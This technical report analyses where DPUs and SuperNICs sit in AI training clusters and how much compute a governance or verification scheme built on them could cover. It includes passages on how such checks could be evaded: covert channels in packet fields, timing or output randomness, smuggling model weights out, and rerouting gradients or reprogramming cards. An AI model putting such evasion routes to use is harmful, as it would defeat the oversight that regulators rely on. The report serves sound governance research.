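# DPUs and SuperNICs in AI training clusters: where they are installed and how much computing power a governance scheme built on them could reach

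## Network cards and the networks of an AI cluster

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system, so it can run software separately from the server it sits in. Data centers also use simpler network cards, which move data but have no general-purpose computer on board. NVIDIA, whose GPUs fill many AI clusters, sells both kinds under the name SuperNIC. Some proposals for verifying or limiting AI training would run their checks on DPUs instead of on the AI chips. These checks can act only on data that passes through the card, and an AI cluster has several separate networks, so a card on one network may never handle the traffic on another.

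Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, and they must constantly exchange results. NVIDIA's reference architecture (a design for customers to copy) for the DGX GB200 SuperPOD, for example, uses racks of 18 servers, called compute trays (NVIDIA, 2025). Each tray holds four GPUs, which are NVIDIA's accelerators, and two Grace processors, which run the tray's operating system and make up the host. Each rack therefore has 72 GPUs. Eight racks form a unit, and the design scales to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs, or more.

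### From one GPU to another

In the simplest setup, each GPU trains a copy of the same model on different examples. After each batch, a GPU holds a gradient, which is a long list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change that each model parameter needs. The GPUs have to combine their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical. Real training runs also split the model itself across GPUs, which adds other traffic.

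If the other GPU is in the same rack, the gradient travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, without passing through a network card. Each GPU's 18 links, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, together carry 1.8 terabytes per second. These links form the scale-up network, which in the GB200 design does not extend beyond the rack.

NVLink does not connect GPUs in different racks, so each tray has four ConnectX-7 cards, one per GPU, to send data between racks. Each card runs at 400 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the NVLink rate. The card reads the gradient directly from the GPU's memory, so the host's processor never handles the data. This is called remote direct memory access (RDMA), and NVIDIA promotes it as a way to cut delay and reduce the load on the host's processor. NVIDIA added a second engine to the newer ConnectX-8 that reads and writes GPU memory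 over a separate path. It did so because bandwidth on the route through the Grace processor was limited, according to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*.

The card then splits the gradient into packets and sends them to its rack's leaf switch. From there they go up to a spine switch, down to the leaf switch of the destination rack, and into another ConnectX-7 card, which writes them into the memory of the receiving GPU. These cards and switches form the back-end network, which can run on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a networking standard from supercomputing. Traffic arrives in bursts because many GPUs synchronize at the same moment. In NVIDIA's Ethernet version, the switches spread the packets over several paths to avoid congestion, and the receiving card must put them back in order.

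Software on the host is therefore poorly placed to inspect a gradient. It can observe the commands that set up a transfer, but the contents bypass it. The contents do pass through the back-end card, which is much of the reason the card is attractive as a site for governance checks.

### From storage to a server

Training data reaches the trays over the front-end network. In the GB200 design, this Ethernet network connects the trays to storage machines elsewhere in the data center and has its own switches, independent of the back-end. A file leaves storage through a leaf switch, crosses a spine switch and another leaf switch, and reaches a BlueField-3 DPU in the tray. Each tray has two of these DPUs with four ports in total, two of which serve only storage. The front-end network also carries user logins, job scheduling, downloads from code repositories and internet traffic.

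Training often reuses the same data, but each file may cross the front-end card only once, because the tray can keep a copy in memory or on its local flash drives if the dataset fits. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model in progress, cross the card on their way to storage. They can run to terabytes, and training stops while the cluster writes them. The front-end card therefore carries a training run's inputs and outputs, but not the gradients exchanged during training. The amount of data crossing it is a weak guide to the amount of training, because a cached dataset can feed many hours of computation without being read from storage again.

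Vendors have several names for each of these networks. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for companies that build clouds on its hardware, calls the front-end the Tenant Access Network or "north-south" network. It calls the back-end the Cluster Interconnect Network, or the "east-west" or "scale-out" network. The guide also includes a fourth network, which administrators use to configure the machines. This network runs at only one gigabit per second per tray and carries no training traffic. Engineers call it out-of-band, meaning that it works independently of the networks that users share.

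### What the cards contain

Every network interface card (NIC) takes data from a server's memory, wraps it in addressed packets, and unwraps the packets that arrive. A traditional NIC does little else, so in a cloud data center the host's cores must run the firewalls, virtual networks and storage software alongside the customer's programs. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) distinguishes SmartNICs from traditional NICs mainly by their ability to execute these infrastructure functions on the card, so that the host's cores run only user applications.

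SmartNICs, as the survey defines them, have general-purpose cores and an operating system independent of the host, so they are much the same as DPUs. Intel calls its version an infrastructure processing unit (IPU). Because the names overlap, it is safer to classify cards by their components. NVIDIA divides the BlueField-3 chip into three layers of hardware, and other cards contain some or all of them.

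The packet hardware is a pipeline of circuits that compares each packet's header with a table of rules and applies the matching action, such as forwarding the packet or encrypting it. It works at the full speed of the network. An operator can change the rules but cannot run an arbitrary program on the hardware.

The card also has 16 small programmable cores next to the pipeline. NVIDIA calls them the data-path accelerator, and programmers write for them in C. According to NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, these cores can send and receive any kind of packet, use the card's encryption and hashing circuits, and respond to incoming messages without help from a larger processor. But their operating system offers no conventional services except scheduling, according to the program of DPDK Summit (2026), which included a talk on the difficulty of bringing DPDK, a software library for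 packet processing, to these cores. The cores also need either the host or the larger processor of a DPU to load their programs. On a card without the larger processor, the host must do it, which is a problem for governance because the host's operator is the party whose training the check would monitor.

A DPU is a network card with a full processor. On a BlueField-3 DPU, this processor has 16 Arm cores, the general type found in phones and many servers, with their own memory. NVIDIA ships one BlueField-3 model with Ubuntu, a standard version of Linux, and says that the card runs ordinary Linux applications. NVIDIA recommends using the cores for control work, so a typical program would decide on the rules and leave the packet hardware to apply them to each packet. In the mode that NVIDIA specifies for its GB300 racks, the Arm cores control the card's network functions and the virtual switch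 between the network and the host. An operator can choose other modes, including one with the Arm cores off.

Cloud companies bought DPUs to isolate tenants (the customers who share their hardware) and to free the host's processor for those customers' work, not to govern AI. This fits the explanation of DPUs' popularity in NVIDIA's *What Is a SuperNIC?*.

### Why the SuperNIC label misleads

NVIDIA introduced the word SuperNIC in November 2023 for a version of the BlueField-3 tuned for traffic between GPUs. It has a narrower task than a DPU, so NVIDIA gave it less computing power and a lower power draw. The lower power draw matters because a server may hold eight SuperNICs. The BlueField-3 hardware manual lists 8 Arm cores and 16 gigabytes of memory for the SuperNICs, compared with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes for the DPUs. A BlueField-3 SuperNIC is still a small computer that can run its own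 software.

The ConnectX-8, a later addition to the SuperNIC range, is twice as fast as a BlueField-3 SuperNIC and also has the packet hardware and the small programmable cores. But its manual lists no Arm cores, and the only memory components it names are a 64-megabyte flash chip and a tiny store for settings. The operating systems in the manual are the host's, where the card's drivers run. The card has some protection against its host because it checks digital signatures before accepting new firmware, so only officially approved versions install. That would help NVIDIA ship a governance function inside the firmware, but it does not give an outside party a separate computer on which to run one.

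| Card | Packet hardware | Small programmable cores | Full processor with its own operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8 SuperNIC | Up to 800 Gb/s | Yes | No |
| BlueField-3 SuperNIC | Up to 400 Gb/s | Yes | 8 Arm cores, 16 GB of memory |
| BlueField-3 DPU | Up to 400 Gb/s | Yes | 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory |

NVIDIA now markets the ConnectX-9, the ConnectX-8 and the BlueField-3 as SuperNICs. Knowing that a cluster uses SuperNICs is therefore not enough to tell whether its back-end cards could run an independent program; that requires the model name. One of the newest products in the DPU line even contains a SuperNIC. NVIDIA describes the BlueField-4 processor in its STX storage rack as combining a Vera CPU with a ConnectX-9 SuperNIC.

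### The cards in one compute tray

The GB300 NVL72 succeeds the GB200 rack and has the same layout of 18 trays with four GPUs each. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists five network cards or chips in each tray. Four are ConnectX-8 SuperNICs, mounted in pairs on two boards, and they serve the back-end network, which carries gradients. The fifth is a BlueField-3 DPU, which serves the front-end network for files and management traffic. The DPU is the only one of the five with its own general-purpose processor, and it does not carry gradients.

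| | GB200 tray | GB300 tray |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 |
| Back-end cards | 4 ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s each | 4 ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s each |
| Front-end cards | 2 BlueField-3 DPUs | 1 BlueField-3 DPU |
| Back-end cards per rack | 72 | 72 |
| DPUs per rack | 36 | 18 |

Between the two generations, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the back-end network and halved the number of DPUs. This change would not affect a governance scheme that needed only one DPU in each tray, but it would halve the processing power available to a scheme that relied on all the DPUs combined.

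The same division holds in NVIDIA's other recent designs. In April 2026, NVIDIA published a reference architecture for the DGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight GPUs of the newer Rubin generation (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the server's back-end network runs through eight ConnectX-9 ports, and a BlueField-4 DPU connects the server to storage and management. Each tray of the larger Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has eight ConnectX-9 cards for traffic between racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

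Buyers do not always follow these NVIDIA recommendations. Some clusters have BlueField-3 SuperNICs on the back-end network, which puts a full processor in the path of the gradients, and Amazon fits its servers with Nitro cards of its own design. The parts list for one tray can show what is possible with a standard NVIDIA system, but an estimate for the largest clusters has to be based on the cards their owners installed.

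## What it means for a DPU-based scheme to cover a cluster

Whether an installed card counts toward a governance scheme depends on the job the card would have to do. Petrie and Aarne (2025) described one such job in detail in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). Their system has a guarantee processor, which monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. A rule might cap the number of operations in a training run. The processor would sign a certificate if the run stayed under the cap, so the developer could prove compliance without showing an auditor its model or data.

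### The network card as an interlock

The guarantee processor needs information that the developer cannot easily fake. Petrie and Aarne would therefore put the processor on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, or give it access to a buffer there. They call a component in this position an interlock. The accelerator chip or its memory could contain an interlock, but only with a lot of help from the manufacturer. They consider the network card the most promising part for third parties to modify.

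One reason is that the card carries the traffic between accelerators in different servers. Another is that a data center can replace it with another company's card, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. The card also handles much less data than the connections closer to the chip. An H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of that would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for NVLink traffic and 0.5% for traffic on the link that leads to the network.

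Besides a secure processor, the design needs the card to provide a readable buffer on the data path, direct access to the accelerator's memory, and encryption, ideally at 800 or 1600 gigabits per second.

Encryption would let the cards control which accelerators can work together. Before a run, the operator would declare which accelerators will exchange data. Each card would then generate a key for its outgoing traffic and send it only to the approved recipients, so no other accelerator could read the data. In one version, the cards would first need permission from an outside governance system. This would reveal the layout of each cluster before training began.

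The buffer would let the guarantee processor read a small sample of the passing data and compare it with what the developer had declared. Petrie and Aarne say an interlock would be easier to build if it only read the buffer and left the encryption to other hardware.

With access to memory, the processor could check more directly by recomputing a random part of a calculation and comparing the result with the GPU's. Ideally it would be as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, the generation in the GB200 and GB300 racks, though Petrie and Aarne think a less powerful one could work.

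The main worked example, counting the operations behind a trained model, shows why it matters how many accelerators have a suitable card. Each interlock would keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that could have influenced its data, and would attach this log to whatever it sent. The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The log would list 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If each accelerator kept only a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Even with a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

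An accelerator without an interlock adds no entry to the log, so data arriving from it could contain the results of any amount of unrecorded computation. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to vouch for outside data or delay it, possibly for months. Neither would work for gradients that arrive from the next rack during a training run, so this method needs interlocks on practically every server in the run.

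The design also has weaknesses that wider adoption would not fix. A full interlock is the only way into the accelerator, whereas a GPU with a back-end card can still take instructions from the host and exchange data with neighboring GPUs over NVLink without going through the card. Direct access to memory would fill some of this gap, although a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake what the card reads. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates this kind of metering as still needing research and development, and notes that the published literature has not addressed how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's input and output passed through a guarantee processor.

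The ConnectX-8 lacks a full processor and the BlueField-3 is slower, so neither meets all of the design's requirements. Petrie and Aarne propose to start by assessing existing cards, such as ConnectX and Amazon's Nitro, and also to design a guarantee processor for manufacturers to build into future cards. Large cloud companies already have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, so either route would need their cooperation.

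### Network taps as an alternative

A network tap is a separate device that copies traffic as it passes, so a verification scheme can use one whatever network card the server contains. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider using taps to verify agreements between states. The taps would record random samples of the data moving between accelerators, and secure computers would compare the samples with the workload the inspected party had declared.

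A tap on the connections between individual chips would reveal more of the computation than a tap between servers, but it would be harder to install. Chip connections run at terabytes per second, and tapping them would require changes to proprietary hardware. Connections between servers run at about 100 gigabytes per second and use more open designs. At either level, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store only samples. The Verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

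*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a gateway on every link between the data center and the outside world, rather than using the back-end network. The gateway would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and send only these to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the data. The Verifier can later pick some of the hashes and require the Prover to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation. About 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a Prover that had misreported 0.1% of its records, regardless of the amount of traffic.

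Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive optical splitters give each party a copy of what the other's device sends, so the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes. The gateway also rewrites unused packet fields and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the Prover could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing.

But the gateway is meant to stop the Prover from smuggling out the results of a secret training run, and would not directly prevent the run itself. It is also imperfect, because a language model's output varies slightly in ways that a rerun cannot fully reproduce, and the Prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token in that variation (a token is a word or part of a word). Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte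 model in under three days. They suggest taps on the back-end network as an additional defense. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that back-end taps would have an upfront cost of roughly 0.2–1.5% of the cost of the data center, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at its boundary.

Another option would be to limit bandwidth instead of reading the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to each other, but the group's outside connection would be fast enough for a chatbot's text and too slow for gradients.

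Verification through the network might therefore still work if DPU adoption were low, but DPUs would lose their main attraction, which is that the data center has already bought and installed them. Baker and colleagues think precise verification could take one tap or sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of new devices. A suitable card already on the data path would save much of the work of installing them.

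### Four tests for an installed card

These requirements lead to four tests. They are cumulative, so a card that fails one does not go on to the next.

1. The server has an offload card.
2. The card carries or controls traffic on the back-end network.
3. The card runs software that the host cannot alter.
4. Someone can reprogram the card for the governance task.

An offload card is any card that takes over networking, storage or security work from the host, including cloud companies' own designs such as Nitro. Almost every modern network card does a little of this, so the first test counts only cards with their own general-purpose processor. A ConnectX-8 does not pass. NVIDIA could in principle build a governance function into its firmware, but that would be a different scheme because it would depend on NVIDIA's cooperation instead of on a separate computer in the server.

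The back-end test excludes DPUs that handle only files and logins. It includes DPUs that control back-end traffic without carrying it, because of designs such as BlueField Astra, in which a BlueField-4 DPU manages the server's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. NVIDIA says that the DPU can set the policies for the back-end network and that the SuperNIC hardware enforces them. Including these DPUs favors DPU-based schemes, because control could be enough for a rule about which servers may communicate, but a scheme that has to read gradients needs a card that carries them.

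Whether a card passes the test of independence from the host depends on how the operator has set it up. A BlueField-3 can pass if its Arm cores are running their own software, but if the operator has switched those cores off, it works as an ordinary network card and fails.

The last test is needed because a card might pass all the others and still not support new uses, for example if fixed circuits handle its back-end traffic and its processor cannot read the data. The new program must also keep up with the full speed of the network, which passing the last test does not guarantee.

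The same card has to pass every test. A GB300 tray fails because its only card with a full processor does not carry the gradients.

### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of some total amount of compute that passes a given test. For test k, it is

C(k) = Σ s(p) × f(p, k)

where the sum runs over all hardware platforms p, s(p) is platform p's share of the total compute, and f(p, k) is the fraction of that platform's compute that passes tests 1 to k. The weights are shares of compute and not numbers of cards, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones. And since the tests are cumulative, coverage can only fall or stay the same from one test to the next.

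Three hypothetical clusters together have the computing power of one million H100s. Cluster A has half of the total. It has DPUs on the front-end network in all but a fifth of its servers, where the buyer left them out. Its back-end network uses simpler cards. Cluster B has 30% of the total and uses BlueField-3 SuperNICs on its back-end network, but the operator has switched off the Arm cores in a third of them. Cluster C has the remaining 20%. A cloud company's own offload cards carry all of its network traffic, but half of them are an older model that cannot load a new program.

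| | Share of compute | Has an offload card | ...on the back-end | ...independent of the host | ...and reprogrammable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cluster B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Cluster C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage | | 90% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The sum for the last column is (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.67) + (0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.3. One report could list the same three clusters as 90% covered and another could list them as 30% covered, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

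A single percentage also does not show how the uncovered compute is distributed. In this example, cluster A has the computing power of 500,000 H100s and no suitable card on its back-end. A developer with access to it could do a very large training run there, however good the checks on the other two clusters were. If a scheme aims to limit the largest training runs, the size of the biggest uncovered cluster may matter more than the average coverage.

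### Independence from the tenant and from the operator

The four tests leave out who controls the card. The host cannot alter the software on a well-configured DPU, but the data center operator normally installs and updates it. If a customer rents the server, the card is independent of the customer but not of the operator.

This fits what cloud companies wanted from DPUs. NVIDIA says that with BlueField Astra, even a tenant who rents the whole machine, with no cloud software on the host, cannot tamper with the SuperNICs' controls. The cloud company sets the network's policies through its own trusted software on the DPU.

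Suppose a regulator limits a developer to a certain number of GPUs for one training run, and every server has a card that passes all four tests. If the developer rents the cluster, the regulator can ask the cloud company to program the cards to block traffic between the servers allotted to the run and any others. The cards will still block this traffic even if the developer replaces the host's operating system. The scheme works as long as the cloud company is honest, but it may not be if it has invested in the developer or depends on it for revenue.

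If the developer owns and runs the cluster, the cards are the same and still pass the tests. But the developer's engineers have the cards' passwords, control the management network and have physical access to the servers. They could load another program, switch off the Arm cores or replace the cards. The cards would be independent of the operator only if an outside party controlled the keys that approve their software and an enclosure or regular inspections protected the hardware.

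The card is least useful where a regulator has the fewest other sources of information. Cloud companies already keep records of who used which chips and for how long, and Ansari rates monitoring through these records as deployable now. But the records do not cover a developer's own data centers, where the developer also controls the cards.

Some arrangements fall between the two cases, such as when a developer leases a whole data center and brings in its own engineers. The deciding factor is then which company administers the cards, and that may not be the company whose name is on the building.

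International agreements raise the standard further. Petrie and Aarne point out that cloud companies could be trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation, but that the parties to an international agreement may have no one they would all trust with such access. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on a cloud company that answers to the state under inspection, so for that government a rented cluster would be no better than an owned one.

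In the invented example, suppose developers own and run clusters A and B, and the cloud company rents out cluster C. Coverage after all four tests was 30%, but 20 percentage points of that came from cluster B, where the developer controls the cards. Only 10% of the compute has a suitable card outside the developer's control, and none of it has a card outside the operator's control.

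## Offload cards on the front-end network

In NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 designs, the DPUs sit on the front-end network. Most hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) use their own DPUs instead of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 in their GB300 servers, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The main users of the BlueField-3 are CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and smaller companies in the same business.

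Chu and colleagues expect the same pattern for BlueField-4 in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with only a handful of customers taking it, mainly CoreWeave and smaller clouds. They expect most hyperscalers to install either their own module or a ConnectX-9, which is cheaper. BlueField-4 is expensive because it is close to a full server. The version for compute trays combines a Grace processor, the type that acts as the host in GB200 racks, with a ConnectX-9 and 128 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as a BlueField-3 DPU has. BlueField-4 is one of the few modules in the Rubin tray that NVIDIA allows customers to change, and hyperscalers are already redesigning their own DPU boards to fit its slot.

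The two substitutes have opposite effects on a governance scheme. A hyperscaler's own DPU keeps a second computer in the server, although only the hyperscaler can program it. A ConnectX-9 has no general-purpose processor, so a server that uses one on the front-end network may have no offload card by the first test. Estimating coverage from the forecast therefore requires knowing how many buyers will choose each substitute.

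### CoreWeave and the smaller GPU clouds

CoreWeave has put BlueField DPUs in every server for years and plans to adopt BlueField-4, according to its *Powering the Future of Innovation*. The DPUs run Nimbus, CoreWeave's own control software. When a customer requests a private network, Nimbus writes the matching rules to the DPU attached to each server. The DPU then wraps the customer's packets in outer packets that carry a network number, a technique called VXLAN, so that they reach only servers in the same private network. CoreWeave says the DPU works in isolation from the host's processor and also routes traffic to the public internet. According to CoreWeave's glossary, the DPU also provides storage and encryption functions, and Nimbus uses it to manage servers as they enter and leave service.

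These cards have most of what a governance scheme needs. They have their own processors, the customer's software cannot change their rules, and CoreWeave has already loaded them with a program that NVIDIA did not write. But CoreWeave describes only front-end tasks, which do not show that the cards pass the back-end test.

Nimbus is useful evidence that a cloud company can run its own control software on DPUs across a whole commercial fleet. It is weaker evidence that those DPUs could inspect large amounts of data, because Nimbus mainly sets rules that the packet hardware applies.

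Smaller clouds can run front-end DPUs independently of the host without writing their own version of Nimbus. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025) is a step-by-step guide to isolating customers with BlueField-3 DPUs on bare-metal servers, which are whole machines that a customer rents without the cloud company's software on the host. BlueField-3 also has its own baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that monitors the hardware. It is less clear how many smaller clouds use this setup, since the evidence for them is mostly the general statement by Chu and colleagues.

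### Azure Boost at Microsoft

Microsoft has confirmed that its GB300 servers contain its own offload card. In *Reimagining AI at scale*, Waqar (2025), who leads cloud hardware engineering at Microsoft, lists the Azure Boost offload accelerator among the design's features. This matters for frontier compute because Microsoft built its first large GB300 cluster for OpenAI's workloads.

Azure Boost is a family of hardware whose members differ in how easily they could run a new program. Microsoft describes a combination of a network adapter of its own design and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) that handles storage. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange by loading a new configuration. It could apply a fixed check to passing data at high speed, but it is not in itself a computer with an operating system.

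In November 2024 Microsoft announced a more capable chip, the Azure Boost DPU. Sindhu (2024), in *Enhancing infrastructure efficiency with Azure Boost DPU*, presents it as a new kind of processor for storing and moving large amounts of data. InfoQ's *Azure Boost DPU* (2024) describes it as a fully programmable chip that combines network, storage and security functions. Waqar mentions Azure Boost but doesn't say whether the GB300 servers use this chip. There is strong evidence that these servers have an offload card, but not that the card uses this DPU. Counting every Azure GB300 server as having a full processor on its front-end card is therefore an assumption.

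Microsoft has also used AMD's Pensando DPUs to speed up network connections for general-purpose virtual machines in Azure, but this does not show that its AI servers contain them.

### Titanium and the Intel IPU at Google

Google documents its front-end cards in more detail. Google Cloud identifies the storage and management interfaces in five types of GPU server as IPUs from Titanium, Google's line of offload hardware. The servers range from the A3 Ultra, which has NVIDIA's older H200 GPUs, through the A4X Max, which has the GB300, to the A5X. The A5X's place in the naming sequence suggests that it is Google's Rubin server. If so, Google has kept its own card for another generation, which would fit the forecast by Chu and colleagues.

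Google also has a back-end card called the "Titanium ML network adapter", which Google Cloud describes as building on NVIDIA's ConnectX-7. A list of servers with "Titanium networking" could therefore mix front-end and back-end cards.

Intel probably makes the chip in at least some of the front-end cards. IPU is Intel's term, and according to Google Cloud, the A4X Max needs an Intel driver for its front-end interfaces. The speeds are also compatible, since the two Titanium cards in an A4X Max provide 400 gigabits per second between them and Intel's E2100 IPU runs at 200. But Google's documentation does not name the chip, and another company could build a card that works with the same driver.

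The difference matters because the E2100 would easily pass the first test. The technology news site Fudzilla reports that it has 16 Arm cores and 48 gigabytes of memory, and that Intel wanted to give Google something comparable to Amazon's Nitro. Intel (2025) described a faster successor, the E2200, with newer Arm cores, 400-gigabit Ethernet and built-in encryption. Chips and Cheese's *Intel’s E2200 “Mount Morgan” IPU at Hot Chips 2025* explains that cloud companies use such chips to set up virtual machines and collect performance data. Collecting performance data is close to the record-keeping a regulator might want.

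The IPU is still an active product line. In April 2026, Intel and Google announced they would expand their joint development of custom IPUs. Google will customize the chips, but the companies disclosed no purchase commitments, according to Bloomberg's *Intel Wins Google Promise to Keep Using Xeon in Data Centers* (2026).

Deployment outside Google is much harder to establish. Fudzilla described the E2100 as the first of the series for customers other than Google, but that does not show that any of them bought it. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) put revenue from purpose-built silicon at nearly three times the previous year's, and *Intel CEO’s Hiring Strategy Reflects Big Bet On ASICs* (Martin, 2026) reports that the custom chip business was approaching $2 billion a year. Neither figure separates IPUs from other custom chips, so the growth cannot be attributed to IPUs. When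 Intel (2026) announced a wider partnership with Microsoft in November, its summary listed advanced packaging, Xeon processors, memory efficiency and security, but not IPUs. Google remains the only large user that these sources identify.

Google's detailed documentation covers only GPU servers, but Google also trains models on tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators of its own design. 3DTested, a hardware site, reports that servers with Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, also contain Titanium controllers. This is plausible, since Google would have the same reasons to offload storage and networking on TPU servers, but one secondary report is not enough to confirm that its TPU clusters use them.

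### Oracle and Meta

Oracle uses AMD's DPUs and, according to TechFinitive's *When two giants collide*, wants to move as many functions as possible to them from the host's processor, in part because AI agents often need data from separate storage machines. Oracle and AMD also worked together on a card called Acceleron. Lockwood, whose notes cover the hardware of several clouds, calls it Oracle's in-house SmartNIC and places it on the back-end network. Both accounts of its origin can be true if Oracle designed the card around AMD's technology.

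It is less certain which card handles the front-end of Oracle's AI servers. Oracle lists a 400-gigabit front-end connection for its server with eight AMD MI355X GPUs but doesn't name the card. For Oracle's planned clusters of newer MI450 GPUs, AMD names Pensando networking, but it sells both DPUs and simpler back-end cards under that brand. Oracle probably uses an AMD DPU on its front-end, but the available evidence doesn't link one to a specific AI server.

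Meta has designed its own network card, FBNIC, which it presents as a NIC and not as a DPU. FBNIC might therefore not pass the first test, even if it were confirmed to be in every server. The statement that most hyperscalers use their own DPUs is too general to establish whether Meta does. An estimate should treat Meta's front-end network as unknown instead of counting it with Google's and Microsoft's.

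More complete sales figures would be of only limited help, because a count of DPUs sold mixes cards for AI servers with cards for ordinary servers and storage. BlueField-4 will make this worse, because NVIDIA puts four of them in each machine of a new storage system for AI models' working memory. BlueField-4 sales could therefore rise without any change in the front-end cards of hyperscalers' GPU servers.

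### What front-end traffic reveals

Google Cloud's front-end network carries training data and checkpoints, as in NVIDIA's design, along with internet and management traffic. For servers that run finished models for users, it also carries prompts and answers.

How much of this data a program on the card could read depends on where it is encrypted. If the host encrypts a file first, the program can read only the size, timing and destination of the packets. If the card encrypts the file, the unencrypted data passes through the card. A card that makes remote storage look like a local disk handles numbered blocks instead of files, so a program would have to work out which blocks belong to a checkpoint.

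Even without the contents, the volumes could support a rough estimate of a training run. In one common setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that guide later updates. If a cluster writes a 10-terabyte checkpoint, the model probably has about 700 billion parameters. Suppose the cards also record enough incoming text for 10 trillion tokens. Training a model that uses all its parameters takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate is

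6 × (7 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

A developer could defeat this estimate without tampering with the card, by training more than once on a locally stored dataset. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate could expose a careless false declaration but not replace the interlock logs that Petrie and Aarne propose.

Newer hardware may make local copies harder to track. In the GB200 and GB300 trays, the BlueField-3 manages the local flash drives, so a program on the DPU might be able to count repeated reads. In the Rubin tray, NVIDIA connects the drives to the ConnectX-9 cards instead, according to Chu and colleagues. Google already does the same with the ConnectX-8 cards in its A4X Max servers. In both designs, repeated reads could bypass the front-end card.

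Remote management also varies between operators. CoreWeave's DPUs help manage each server's life cycle, and Google's front-end network carries management traffic for the host. Microsoft's GB300 design has a separate secure module for control. A scheme that relied on the front-end card to record when a server starts or changes its software would therefore need a different design for each cloud.

The gradients that servers exchange during training normally bypass all these cards. Google even prevents customers from using the back-end cards in its A4 and A3 Ultra servers for anything but traffic between GPUs. The capacity of the two networks shows how much data a front-end scheme would miss. These are the maximum rates for one server, with the figures for Azure from Microsoft:

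| Server | Front-end | Back-end | Back-end capacity relative to front-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google A4X, 4 GPUs (GB200) | 400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 4 times |
| Google A4X Max, 4 GPUs (GB300) | 400 Gb/s | 3,200 Gb/s | 8 times |
| Oracle, 8 MI355X GPUs | 400 Gb/s | 3,200 Gb/s | 8 times |
| Azure ND GB300 v6, 4 GPUs | 160 Gb/s | 3,200 Gb/s | 20 times |

Google doubled the capacity of the back-end network between the A4X and the A4X Max but left the front-end unchanged. The front-end is still fast enough to help a developer evade a scheme that controlled only the back-end. The developer could send gradients over the front-end, more slowly, and reduce the delay by compressing them or exchanging them less often. A back-end scheme would therefore also need some control over the front-end.

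Gradients normally stay off the front-end network, but training across several data centers may be a partial exception. Microsoft says that newer Azure Boost hardware supports RDMA between regions for AI training. Gradients passing between sites might therefore cross an Azure Boost card, while gradients within each site stayed on InfiniBand. Microsoft describes this as a feature of Azure Boost in general, so the GB300 servers may not work this way.

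### Governance tasks for a front-end card

Front-end cards are better suited to controlling what enters and leaves a cluster than to measuring the work inside it. The back-end test does not apply when the cards are used for this kind of control, but the other three tests do.

An offload card could make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the server. Microsoft reports that a GB300 rack has generated about 1.1 million tokens per second, or about 61,000 for each of its 18 servers. At roughly four bytes per token, one server's answers would need only about 2 megabits per second. The server's front-end connection is 80,000 times as fast and could send out a one-terabyte model in 50 seconds. If the card limited outgoing traffic to 2 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 46 days.

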